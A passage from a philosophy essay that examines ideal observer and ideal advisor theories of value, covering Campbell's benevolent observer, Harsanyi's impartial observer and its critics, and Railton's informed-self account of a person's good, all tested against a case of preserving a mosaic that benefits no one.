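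### A judge who is benevolent by definition

Campbell observes that benevolence is one of the traits that Hume's and Smith's judges admire, but that neither philosopher starts by assuming the judge is benevolent. He finds the closest early version of a benevolent observer in Francis Hutcheson, who taught Smith. In 1728 Hutcheson held that one way a person can be obliged to do something is if every spectator who fully considers the circumstances must approve of it. In 1725 he had written that the best action is the one that produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers.

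On Campbell's own theory, something is morally valuable if and only if, and because, it elicits a certain kind of attitude from a properly informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise minimal observer. The main terms have precise meanings:

- A *properly informed* observer knows all the relevant facts.
- A *rational* observer draws the conclusions that follow from what she knows, and desires each means to her ends in proportion to how well it works.
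- A *benevolent* observer cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Campbell calls this a *final care*. A racing driver's concern for speed isn't a final care if he wants speed only in order to win.
- A *minimal* observer has the simplest psychology that allows her to have the other three traits. Without this condition, she might also want everyone to raise their left arm at 4.23 on Tuesdays, and then doing so would be morally valuable.

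Only attitudes that don't aim at truth, such as wishes, fears and loves, count. Beliefs don't, because it would be circular to define a valuable thing as one the observer believes to be valuable.

Somebody's welfare is the only thing this observer cares about for its own sake, so she can want the mosaic to survive only as a means to it, and here the mosaic's survival benefits nobody. The second premise therefore seems to be false of her. But why should an ideal observer care about nothing else for its own sake?

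Campbell begins with Richard Henson's 1956 complaint that nothing in Firth's list ensures that the observer would favour happiness over unhappiness. The "otherwise normal" condition doesn't ensure it either, because what is normal can change. If an accident killed everyone except the sadists, a normal observer would be a sadist. A theorist could instead specify the psychology that is normal now, but value would still depend on what human beings happen to be like. Campbell then asks why anyone would want the observer to resemble an ordinary person. Presumably ordinary people have something important that sadists and psychopaths lack. He proposes that they care about welfare for its own sake, and he puts that care directly into the definition of the observer. He doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive.

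The last step depends heavily on the comparison with sadists. A sadist may be very fond of mosaics, so the comparison doesn't identify love of beauty as a trait he lacks. If Campbell had compared ordinary people with someone kind who had no interest in beauty, history or fairness, he would have found different traits missing. The comparison gives a reason to include concern for welfare, but not to exclude everything else.

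Campbell has a separate test for what is valuable in itself, which compares candidates such as welfare and freedom. He thinks there is clearly some moral pressure to flip a switch that would greatly increase everyone's welfare without changing how free they are. He feels no pressure to flip a switch that would increase freedom without changing welfare. If other people do, he suggests that this may be because freedom usually increases welfare, so they have come to value it for its own sake.

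The same test works for the mosaic. Flipping a switch would preserve it forever and leave no one better or worse off. Many people would flip the switch, and not just because they weren't sure what else to do with it. Campbell could explain their reaction in the same way, since beautiful things usually please somebody. But their concern for welfare might have a similar explanation, and he admits that he and a sincere opponent would reach a stalemate.

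### From benevolence to utilitarianism

This account of the observer leads to utilitarianism in a few steps. She cares about nothing in itself except welfare, and she gives no creature's welfare extra weight because of whose it is. She also knows that an act giving 100 units of welfare to each of two people would produce 200 in total. So she prefers whichever outcome contains more total welfare. Campbell calls the result a non-standard form of utilitarianism, partly because he would replace talk of duties with talk of what is better or worse.

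Campbell also accepts what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of very happy people, there could be a much larger one whose lives are barely worth living but whose total welfare is greater. Campbell's observer prefers the larger population. He argues that people find this repugnant partly because they imagine which world they would rather live in, and partly because they are bad at adding up a vast number of small amounts.

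In another of Campbell's cases, there are a million happy people, and flipping a switch would create a hundred million more. The newcomers would be equally happy but completely isolated from the original million, who would gain nothing. The observer wants someone to flip the switch. This outcome may still be better for somebody, since whether the newcomers benefit from coming into existence is a difficult question. But Campbell also considers positive experiences that no individual has, influenced by Parfit's arguments that facts about persons are less deep than they seem. He believes there would be reason to create a world full of such experiences.

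By stipulation, that world isn't good for anyone. So even a judge who cares only about welfare can prefer an outcome with no beneficiary, if she cares about welfare in itself and not about the individuals who have it. (Campbell admits that the result is strange. If welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, a pleasure that nobody has isn't welfare at all, and perhaps his observer shouldn't want it.)

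The philosopher Christian Coons proposes a different judge, an *ideal carer*, who cares about individuals and wants welfare for their sake. He imagines a civil servant who is devoted to promoting human welfare but doesn't care about any human being. The civil servant may make the right decisions, but he seems to miss the point of promoting welfare. Campbell replies that his own observer is unlike the civil servant, because real care for welfare involves having imagined other people's experiences and makes her liable to grief, regret and love. He also finds it absurd that Coons's carer would be indifferent to creating the hundred million happy people.

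Coons's carer, though, provides a better basis for rejecting the second premise. Someone who wants things only for the sake of particular individuals has no reason to want what does nothing for any of them. But Coons prefers this judge partly because it seems pointless to bring about a state that isn't worth bringing about for anyone's sake. This reason is very close to the beneficiary requirement, so anyone who doubts the requirement will probably doubt the reason too.

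### Observers with virtues drawn from human ideals

Kawall's theory of a virtuous observer needs an independent account of the virtues, and his dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), offers a procedure for finding one. He starts with the traits that psychologically healthy human beings consider ideal. Imagined observers with those traits are "semi-ideal", and fully ideal observers have the traits that the semi-ideal observers consider ideal. On his theory, an action is right if and only if a virtuous ideal observer would declare it right.

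The extra step gives people's ideals a chance to improve. A population that admired toughness and shrewdness would produce tough, shrewd semi-ideal observers, and these observers might be shrewd enough to see the harm toughness does and admire gentleness more. Kawall also argues that people have reason to accept these observers' judgements because the observers' traits come from human ideals. His procedure has an advantage over Campbell's because the theorist doesn't directly choose what the observer ends up caring about. But the theorist may still make some choices at the start. If a person counts as psychologically unhealthy only because he enjoys cruelty, the procedure already includes a moral judgement.

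However, the procedure does not guarantee a judge whose only virtue is benevolence, because people also admire honesty and loyalty. Suppose a woman promised a dying friend that she would burn a box of blank paper. Burning it would waste her afternoon, and her choice would make no other difference to anyone's welfare. A loyal and honest observer might still want her to burn it. Kawall's account therefore gives the observer's virtues a better foundation but does not make the second premise false.

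### The circularity objection

Jonathan Harrison came to think that ideal observer theorists choose an observer's traits because they already approve of them, and would change the traits if the observer approved of the wrong things. He compared this to rigging an election. Campbell replies that his definition isn't circular in form, because it explains moral value in terms of impartial care for welfare and doesn't mention moral value again. His reasons for choosing the definition do rely on his moral beliefs. But he is proposing a concept of moral value for people to adopt, and any such proposal has to start from some idea of what morality is about, which is why nobody would adopt an observer who cared only about destroying red barns in Ohio.

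This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't turn it into an argument against the mosaic. Someone who thinks that the mosaic matters can say that morality is partly about such things, and she learns nothing new from hearing that a judge who cares only about welfare would disagree. Campbell more or less accepts this when he says that his observer makes "no argumentative progress" over *welfarism*, the view that only welfare matters in itself.

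Smith's spectator is less open to the charge of rigging. Ben-Moshe insists that a theorist mustn't define the conditions for a good judge by whether they produce the right results. A spectator who develops from ordinary efforts to correct ignorance and bias can meet this requirement. But then nobody can guarantee what he will approve of, and he may want the villagers to tend the sailor's grave.

Another possible circle concerns welfare. A benevolent judge wants what is good for people. If "good for Maria" meant "what a benevolent judge wants for Maria", the judge would have to know what was good for Maria before wanting it, but nothing would be good for Maria until the judge wanted it. A benevolent observer theory therefore needs an account of welfare that doesn't depend on what the judge wants. Stephen Darwall does define a person's welfare as what it would be rational to want for her sake,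 so he needs an account of caring that doesn't already rely on the idea of her welfare.

Who gains and who loses then depends on the account of welfare. If welfare is pleasure, the man who laughs and sings is doing well, and the villagers only lose by preserving the mosaic. If welfare also includes the use of reason, the man has suffered a terrible loss without noticing it. And if living above a beautiful thing is good for people even when they never see or care about it, the villagers do benefit from the mosaic, so preserving it is no longer an example of an outcome that helps nobody. Campbell tries to leave the question open, though he says his theory fits best with accounts on which welfare consists of mental states.

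A defender's best answer is to separate the question of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it from the question of what makes one outcome better than another. A theorist can answer the first without mentioning any judge, for instance by saying that welfare is pleasure, which is a psychological matter. The benevolent judge, whose wishes depend on facts about welfare, then helps to answer the second. The account isn't circular, because those facts don't depend on her wishes.

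I think this answer works, but it leaves the judge with less to do.

Once a theorist has an account of welfare and a rule for combining gains and losses, anyone can rank the outcomes without consulting the observer. One thing the observer still adds is a wider range of verdicts. Campbell's observer can have wishes about people's characters and habits as well as about outcomes, and these wishes can conflict. She might want a man to be someone who keeps his promises, but also want him to break one today because a lie would make his friend happier and healthier.

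The benevolent observer also explains why welfare matters morally: it matters because she cares about it. Campbell argues that this doesn't make the value of welfare a matter of luck. If "cool" means whatever people in their twenties in Brooklyn call cool, then portable record players might easily not have been cool. But a benevolent observer who didn't care about welfare is a contradiction in terms, so on his theory welfare is valuable in every possible world. However, a theorist can easily get this kind of necessity by choosing a different definition. If the observer were defined as someone whose only final care was for ancient mosaics, the mosaics' survival would be valuable in every possible world too.

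## One impartial judge weighing some people's gains against others' losses

If clearing the drains above the mosaic also keeps ten villagers' houses from flooding, it satisfies the beneficiary requirement. But the other ninety villagers, who do the work and get nothing for it, can still ask why they should care what an impartial judge prefers.

The economist John Harsanyi gave an unusually exact account of how such a judge would weigh gains against losses. From 1953, he described an observer who compares societies as if she didn't know which of their members she would be. William Vickrey had briefly suggested something similar in 1945. Harsanyi's observer judges by choosing between gambles rather than by sharing people's feelings, as Hume's and Smith's spectators do.

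### How Harsanyi's observer chooses

Suppose that the observer is comparing two outcomes for a society of five people.

1. She imagines that she will be one of the five, without knowing which.
2. She gives herself an equal chance, one in five, of being each of them.
3. She imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If one of them loves solitude and lives alone, she counts that as a good life, even if she hates being alone herself.
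4. She chooses the outcome that gives her the highest *expected utility*, which is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together.

A person's utilities are numbers that represent her preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, so that a banana gets the number 1 and a coconut gets 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a 50 per cent chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), a strawberry gets 0.5. If she is indifferent when the chance of a banana is only 10 per cent, a strawberry gets 0.1. Numbers like these can represent her preferences between all gambles as long as those preferences obey certain rules, for instance that if she prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third, she prefers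 the first to the third.

Harsanyi's observer ranks an outcome *x* in a society of *n* people by the formula

W(x) = (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)]

where u₁(x) is the first person's utility in that outcome, and so on. This is simply the average. In the following example, outcome A treats everyone alike and outcome B doesn't.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
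| Each of four people | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| The fifth person | 10 | −20 | −30 |
| Average | 10 | 12 | +2 |

In A, the observer gets 10 whoever she turns out to be. In B, she has a four in five chance of 20 and a one in five chance of −20, for an expected value of 16 − 4 = 12. So she chooses B, although the fifth person loses 30 and gets nothing in return. Campbell's benevolent observer would make the same choice, because she adds up welfare, and the total is 60 in B and 50 in A.

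Harsanyi's observer would let the villagers rest, assuming that their utilities reflect only how their own lives go. Preserving the mosaic lowers every villager's utility, and the observer's average includes only those utilities. Harsanyi wanted this result. In a companion argument, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain in detail, he assumed that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. He meant this principle to keep "impersonal cultural values" out of moral evaluation.

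### What the average assumes

*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Harsanyi's claim that rational impersonal preferences must follow the average "without any additional ethical postulates". Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the argument and finds that it needs four assumptions:

- *Expected utility.* The observer's preferences between gambles on who she will be obey the rules of expected utility theory.
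- *Equal chance.* She morally prefers one outcome to another if and only if she would rather have an equal chance of being anyone in it.
- *Consideration of others.* When she compares being Neil in one outcome with being Neil in another, she follows Neil's own preference. (Harsanyi made an exception for antisocial preferences such as sadism.)
- *Uniformity.* Every observer ranks these gambles in the same way.

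Mongin divides the case for equal chance into two steps and thinks neither is logically compelling. The first is that the observer, being impartial, should choose as if she didn't know her position. The second is that, since she doesn't know it, she should treat every position as equally likely. But not knowing which person she will be doesn't imply that the chances are equal. Rawls denied that a chooser in this state should use probabilities at all, and a chooser who looked only at the worst position in each outcome would choose A.

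A defender could say that equal chances are a way of treating people equally. Mongin thinks this weakens the argument, which was interesting because it started from ignorance and reached a moral conclusion. If equal treatment is a premise, the premises already contain part of that conclusion.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, about what the utilities measure. Suppose that the numbers in the table are amounts of welfare. Expected utility theory allows the observer to be cautious about welfare, so she doesn't have to maximise its average. If she minds each unit below zero twice as much as she values a unit above it, the fifth person's −20 counts as −40. B then averages 8, and she chooses A without violating the theory. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, uses the name "Bernoulli" for the premise that choices between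 gambles show the size of welfare differences, and regards it as much more contestable than Harsanyi realised.

To use the formula, we also have to know how one person's units compare with another's. Ann's choices show that a strawberry is halfway between a coconut and a banana for her, but they don't show whether her whole scale is longer than Bob's. If we doubled all of the fifth person's utilities, to 20 in A and −40 in B, they would represent her preferences just as accurately, but A would then average 12 and B only 8.

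Mongin concludes that the argument from impartiality cannot fully establish utilitarianism. An impartial judge could therefore prefer A. But even if every number in the table is correct and the observer is right to maximise the average, the fifth person still has grounds for complaint.

### The gamble that the fifth person never took

The observer accepts B because a four in five chance of gaining 10 is worth more to her than a one in five chance of losing 30. Her possible gains make up for her possible loss because both would be hers. But the fifth person, who actually bears the loss, never had a four in five chance of gaining. Her farm, for example, might be where the other four want a reservoir.

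Suppose instead that the five people drew straws to decide whose land to flood. Each would have an expected utility of 12 before the draw, and so a selfish reason to take part. The loser would at least have received a good chance of gaining. In Harsanyi's case there is no draw. Someone could tell the fifth person that she would have accepted the gamble had she not known who she was, but she was never in a position to make that bargain.

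Rawls made a closely related objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A man can sensibly have a painful operation in March to avoid worse pain in June, because the same man suffers and benefits. Rawls argued that classical utilitarianism applies this way of choosing to a whole society, through a sympathetic spectator who imagines many people as one. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this the objection from the *separateness of persons*.

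In *Good and Good For*, Tenenbaum explains what the objection implies for someone who loses. Suppose that justice requires Bill to give up some of his income for people who are worse off. Bill may agree that this is good, even though it isn't good for him, and he may even be willing to pay. But he needn't think that their gain makes up for his loss, as a later gain of his own would.

Tenenbaum gives another example: Paris inherits a fortune from a distant relative she never met. It makes sense for Paris to be glad that the money went to her rather than someone else. Other things being equal, an impartial observer has no reason to care which of them gets it. Similarly, Harsanyi's observer would like B just as much if one of the other four lost 30 instead. She knows that someone ends up at −20, but who it is doesn't matter to her, though it matters a great deal to the fifth person.

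Rawls objected that a spectator who takes on everybody's desires at once turns many people into one. This objection fits Harsanyi's observer somewhat less well, because she expects to live only one of the five lives. But she still treats the five lives as possible results of a single person's gamble, so she settles a conflict between five people by asking what would be prudent for one person.

Utilitarians can reply that the observer gave the fifth person's loss the same weight, unit for unit, as the others' gains, and would have chosen A if that loss had been greater than 40. Tenenbaum quotes a philosopher who sees no reason to treat trade-offs between people differently from trade-offs within one person's life, since the same values are at stake in both.

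Counting everyone answers the complaint that the observer overlooked somebody, but the fifth person complained that she got nothing back, and being counted doesn't compensate her.

The other utilitarian reply, which is harder to answer, is that refusing the trade also leaves four people worse off than they could have been, with nothing in return. If B were already in place, moving to A would take 10 from each of them to help the fifth person. So if it were always wrong to impose an uncompensated loss, moving in either direction would be wrong. The objector therefore has to explain why the fifth person's loss matters more than the other four's. She could say that it is larger than any of theirs, or that the fifth person ends up much worse off than everyone else.

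### Justifying the loss to the person who bears it

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test that takes both of these facts into account. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Applying the test means comparing, one at a time, the objections that individuals could make on their own behalf.

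The fifth person's objection to B is that she would lose 30 and end up at −20. Each of the other four can object to A, but only because he would miss out on 10 and stay at 10. They can't combine their objections into one worth 40, because none of them stands to lose 40. The fifth person has the strongest objection, so the test favours A.

In Scanlon's example, a man is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is receiving very painful electric shocks. To free him immediately, his rescuers would have to interrupt a football match that many people are watching. On Harsanyi's formula, enough slightly disappointed viewers would justify leaving him there until the match ends. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him immediately, however many people are watching.

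That seems right about the football match, but the test looks worse when the individual losses are close in size. Suppose one person would lose 11 so that a million people could each gain 10. If we compare objections only one person at a time, hers is the strongest, so the million must forgo their gains. It is hard to believe that the difference between 10 and 11 should decide this.

An impartial judge could also take a position between Harsanyi's and Scanlon's. She might add up everybody's gains and losses but give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view known as *prioritarianism*. With enough extra weight she would choose A, and she could still accept the trade that helps a million people. (A judge who valued equality for its own sake would favour A too, though she might also want equality when it helps nobody.)

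Scanlon's test is about what people may do to one another, not which outcome is better, so it doesn't refute the premise that an idealised judge's preference makes an outcome better. But on Scanlon's view, people who want to bring about B have to justify it to the fifth person, and they can't do so just by saying that the observer prefers it.

### Whether a judge can take on other people's tastes

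All of this assumes that the fifth person's 30 and the others' 10 are on the same scale. Harsanyi's observer is supposed to provide that scale by imagining being each person in turn. Economists say she has *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, with each person's own tastes.

The observer may need a lot of imagination to form these preferences. Mongin recalls an example of Sen's about a devout Muslim who eats pork and a devout Hindu who eats beef. The observer would have to decide which is worse, breaking Muslim law as someone who accepts it or breaking Hindu law as someone who accepts it.

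In 1961 Jerome Rothenberg objected that an observer who fully entered another person's mind would no longer be the one making the judgement. Adler develops a related objection with the case of Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980 who has to compare a life of Cleopatra's with a life of Shakespeare's. If she does this by imagining that she has all of each person's attributes, she has to imagine being born in the first century BC, and then in the sixteenth century AD. Many philosophers think a person's approximate time of birth is essential to who she is. If they are right, Sue is comparing two impossible situations.

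Sue could leave out the attributes she couldn't possibly have had, but some of these may affect how well a life goes. She could instead compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside. But then she couldn't distinguish Shakespeare from someone Adler calls Fakespeare, who has exactly the same experiences, including the same confidence in his plays, although they are junk. Adler thinks Shakespeare has a much better life, though anyone who thinks welfare consists only of experiences would disagree.

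Mongin, following Harsanyi's later work, suggests that the observer only has to ask whether she would prefer to be in a certain situation and under the influence of whatever caused another person's preferences. She doesn't have to become that person, which avoids the puzzle about identity. But Adler points out that this approach leaves out anything that doesn't influence preferences. For example, a mild illness might make someone's life worse without changing what he wants.

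Adler also argues that an extended preference may have nothing to do with welfare. A spectator who thinks that wrongdoers ought to suffer might prefer, on moral grounds, to be a wrongdoer in prison rather than one who got away. Boris, who wanted the cell for Hale, might well have this preference, but it would not show that the prisoner has the better life.

Adler proposes replacing this kind of imagining with sympathy, by which he means caring about someone for her own sake. Hume used the word to mean sharing someone's feelings. Without having to imagine being Cleopatra, Sue can ask whether, out of concern for her, she would prefer that Cleopatra die of a snakebite or spend the rest of her life in a Roman prison. This concern also keeps Sue's moral opinions about punishment from distorting her answer.

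This works well for comparing two possible lives of the same person. But Sue can't be wholly devoted to both Cleopatra and Shakespeare at the same time, so when the comparison is between different people, Adler has the spectator judge which of them is better off. The five-person example needs this kind of comparison. The observer can tell through sympathy that B is bad for the fifth person, but she needs some other way to judge whether it is three times as bad for that person as it is good for each of the others.

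### When people rank the same lives differently

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that extended preferences make sense but can't ground comparisons of well-being between people, as Harsanyi intended. They discuss the *preference-satisfaction theory* of welfare, on which one thing is better for a person than another if she would prefer it for herself when rational and fully informed. Such a theory can't rely on the spectator's judgement that one person is better off than another, because it is supposed to explain, in terms of preferences, what makes that judgement true.

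Their defence of extended preferences begins with a story from the philosopher John Perry. Perry noticed that somebody was spilling sugar in a supermarket, but he didn't realise that it was him. Believing "I am making a mess" is different from believing that somebody is making a mess, and even from believing that John Perry is. Preferences can be about oneself in the same way. Sue can prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare without imagining the impossible situation in which Sue Dean *is* Cleopatra.

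Formally, the judge ranks pairs that consist of a possible world and a person in it, which philosophers call *centred worlds*. She does not have to forget who she is to do this, since people often prefer things they know to be false. For example, a sick man can prefer to be well while knowing that he is sick.

This seems a good answer to the worry about identity. A bigger problem is that people have different extended preferences. Harsanyi thought people would agree if the descriptions of the lives included everything that had caused each person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reply with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a banker with a banker's values, and Neil would rather be the banker. Adding the causes of those values to the descriptions doesn't help, because Olga and Neil would each still rank the longer descriptions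 under the influence of their own upbringing.

A person's extended preferences can also change over time. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines an artist called Paul who rates the life of a successful banker, including the banker's tastes, at only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Paul became that banker, he might rate it at 1. It isn't obvious which number an observer should use for him.

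Mongin points out that without agreement, each observer has her own average. If Olga puts the fifth person's life in B at −20 and Neil puts it at −40, Olga's average for B is 12 and Neil's is 8. She therefore chooses B and he chooses A, although both are impartial and follow Harsanyi's instructions.

A preference-satisfaction theorist could try to combine everyone's extended preferences into one ranking. Greaves and Lederman show how this can go wrong. Suppose that Olga and Neil would each rather live under policy P than under policy Q. But everybody, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under Q than Neil under P, and would rather be Neil under Q than Olga under P. If the ranking respects both what people want for themselves and what everybody agrees on, then:

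- Olga under P is better off than Olga under Q;
- Olga under Q is better off than Neil under P;
- Neil under P is better off than Neil under Q;
- Neil under Q is better off than Olga under P.

The ranking goes round in a circle, so Olga under P comes out better off than herself.

The circle could not arise if everyone had to accept Neil's ranking of his own possible lives, as Mongin's assumption of consideration of others requires. But people can be informed and consistent without accepting his ranking. Olga might think so little of a banker's values that she wants to live as an academic even if she comes to have those values and they go unsatisfied. If the theory counts preferences like hers, it may imply that something is better for Neil even though he doesn't prefer it. This conflicts with the idea that people's own preferences determine what is good for them.

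The theorist could also require that a rational person never rank one life below another when she knows it to be at least as good. Everyone would then have to accept Neil's ranking of his own possible lives. But if informed and rational people still disagreed about whether Neil's life was better than Olga's, the theory would imply that neither life was better and that they weren't equally good. In a sizable population, somebody will probably disagree about almost any pair of lives, so the theory would allow hardly any comparisons between different people's lives.

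Finally, the theorist could require a rational person's preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly. Everyone would then agree, but what Robert would prefer if he were rational might depend on whether Sarah existed. The reason would be that his preferences had to match the ones she would have if she were rational, not that he cared about her. The explanation would also be circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics.

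They recommend that preference-satisfaction theorists give up on extended preferences and look elsewhere for a common scale. One possibility is to compare people by how high an outcome comes in each person's own ranking. Another is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that people can compare directly, as parents do when they say one child wants an ice cream more than the other does. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure doesn't need any of this, because she can compare people's brain states. But then the observer could use the facts about pleasure to find out how much the fifth person loses, without having to imagine being her.

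## An informed version of a person as the judge of that person's good

The fifth person could object that Harsanyi's observer had no special concern for her. An ideal advisor avoids this objection because she is an informed version of the fifth person herself, so she doesn't trade that person's losses against anybody else's gains. If what the advisor wants for the person is good for that person, satisfying the advisor's preferences always benefits at least one person.

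### Lonnie and the better-informed Lonnie

People want many things only because they don't know enough about them, which is a problem for the simple view that whatever a person wants is good for her. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a corrected view, that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and could adequately imagine the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick wasn't satisfied with this, because he thought people also regard their own good as something they rationally ought to pursue.

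In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed correcting a person's desires through "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly brings the available facts vividly to mind, and asked which desires would survive. He described this process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Brandt limited the facts to the accepted science of the person's day and other publicly accessible evidence. According to Hawkins's *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014), critics found cases in which a crucial fact fell outside these limits, and this helped push philosophers towards requiring full information. For instance, if all the doctors of a period recommended bleeding for a fever, a patient's desire for the treatment could survive Brandt's procedure even though the bleeding would weaken him.

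Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, reprints the 1986 essay in which he sets out one of the most developed theories of this kind. It has five steps:

1. Start with an actual person, A.
2. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about his body, mind, capacities, circumstances and history, including the relevant laws of nature. The result is A+, who also never fails to choose suitable means to his ends.
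3. Ask A+ to imagine being in A's actual condition and circumstances. His own current wants don't matter here. The question is "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want", or to pursue, in that position.
4. The facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to this answer give A an *objective interest*.
5. Something is "non-morally good for A" if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A's.

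"Non-morally good for A" means good for A in the sense of welfare. (An informed person may also want things that have nothing to do with her own life, so a theorist needs some way to keep those wishes out of her good.)

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk because he is homesick and milk is familiar. He doesn't realise that he is also dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration, while plenty of clear fluid would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, knows all this, and he also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids. He would still want himself to desire them if he were in Lonnie's place. On Railton's account, the clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, despite his craving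 for milk, which isn't.

On a shorter formula, where Lonnie's good is whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, a visit to the doctor couldn't be good for Lonnie, because Lonnie-Plus already knows the diagnosis. Lonnie-Plus may also have lost his taste for lukewarm soda after vividly imagining every drink in the world, although Lonnie would find it comforting. The longer formula applies Lonnie-Plus's knowledge to the needs and tastes of Lonnie, who lacks it. It also gives Lonnie-Plus a personal stake, because he has to choose as if he were about to become Lonnie.

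Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. He rejects the natural constitutive reading of the theory, on which the fluids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. Railton's view is close to the tracking reading, but the advisor still helps define what counts as good. The facts that make fluids good for a dehydrated traveller have little in common with the facts that make philosophy a good career for a student with the right aptitudes. They belong together because an informed version of each person would respond to them with the same sort of wish.

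In Railton's story, Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, and soon feels much worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles, and wakes the next morning feeling much better. After more trips like this he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why they help. Another traveller, Tad, wants clear fluids from the start and recovers while Lonnie is still listless. Railton concludes that objective interests can help explain how satisfied people are and how their desires change. But he expects only a correlation between what the informed self would want and what makes the actual person feel better. He also accepts that someone can live a normal life without ever recognising some of his most fundamental interests.

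Lonnie's case is persuasive mainly because he feels better. Lonnie's doctor would recommend the same drink, and so would someone who thinks that welfare is pleasure. The theory faces a harder test when the advisor recommends something that the actual person will never be glad of.

### Whether the informed self still speaks for the actual one

Anna, who spent an hour alone with the mosaic and felt nothing, may be such a case. Suppose the informed Anna has the imagination of a great art historian, finds the mosaic deeply moving, and would want the actual Anna to seek out that hour. It isn't clear that this makes the hour good for the actual Anna.

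Railton recognised this worry. In another essay from 1986, "Facts and Values", he wrote that what is intrinsically good for a person must be connected with what that person would find attractive or compelling, at least if rational and aware. Hawkins quotes his remark that a view without this connection would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers who defend a resonance requirement often start from this passage.

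Whether the hour passes the test depends on how we read the qualification about being rational and aware. If it is enough that the informed Anna would be moved, the hour passes. But then the advisor's recommendations will nearly always pass, because the test relies on the advisor's own reactions. If the actual Anna has to be capable of caring, the hour passes only if she could come to respond, perhaps after a few more visits. A sensible advisor who knew that Anna would never respond might not recommend the hour. However, the definition doesn't require the advisor to be sensible in this way, and she might think that people should spend time with great art even if they feel nothing.

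The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a more general problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Becoming fully informed requires a vivid grasp of other ways of living, which can change what a person notices and cares about. Suppose Maria, who is choosing between two cities, is shy and happiest with two old friends. To know vividly what life in the larger city could be like, her advisor has to know how it feels to love crowds. By the time the advisor has also grasped what it is like to be a soldier, a nun and a celebrated singer, she may find Maria's friends dull. She may still be the same human being as Maria, but Maria can reasonably ask why the advisor's wishes should have any authority over her good.

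A defender can reply that the two-level formula already allows for this. The advisor has to say what she would want if she were about to become shy Maria again, with Maria's friends and dislike of crowds, so her own love of crowds is irrelevant, as is the fact that she doesn't need a map.

This deals with the advisor's tastes but not with her values. Suppose she knows that Maria would be more content in the smaller city but would accomplish more in the larger one. She can't tell from these facts alone whether contentment or accomplishment matters more. If she relies on her own values, which her extraordinary education has shaped, Maria can ask why she should be judged by those values. If she relies on Maria's present values, they may be as ill-informed as Lonnie's craving for milk. And if she has to choose whatever is best for Maria, the theory is circular, like one that defines Maria's good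 by what a benevolent judge wants for her.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel described how an advisor's verdict could go badly wrong. Some people say they would rather die than survive an accident with severe brain damage. An advisor with unlimited powers of thought might feel the same when she imagines having the slow and forgetful mind of her ordinary self, Maria, and so want Maria to die. On Railton's formula, death would then be good for Maria, even though she is healthy and enjoys her life.

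Sobel doesn't need to show that advisors would usually react like this, because a definition of what is good for someone has to be right in every case. Neither full information nor perfect reasoning about means and ends clearly rules the reaction out.

The obvious reply is that the advisor has confused a life much worse than hers with a life not worth living. Suppose Maria's life has a value of 10, the advisor's life 1,000, and death 0. The advisor would lose 990 by becoming Maria, but what is good for Maria depends only on her own loss, which would be 10 if she died.

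This seems right, but it assumes that Maria's life has a value before the advisor gives a verdict, and the verdict was supposed to explain that value. Forbidding the advisor ever to recommend death wouldn't help, since death may be better for someone who faces nothing but agony. The defender has to say that a wish for Maria's death counts if it responds to her agony, but not if it responds to the contrast between the two lives. The natural explanation is that agony is bad for a person whatever her advisor thinks.

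Sobel also doubted that one advisor could know all the lives she had to compare. Some lives may be impossible to know without living them, and living one can change how she would experience another. For example, nobody who remembers a hundred other lives can find out what it is like to have known only one village. Sobel considered an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But she would then remember the villager's contentment without being able to share it, because of everything else she remembered, and might misjudge how much it was worth to the villager.

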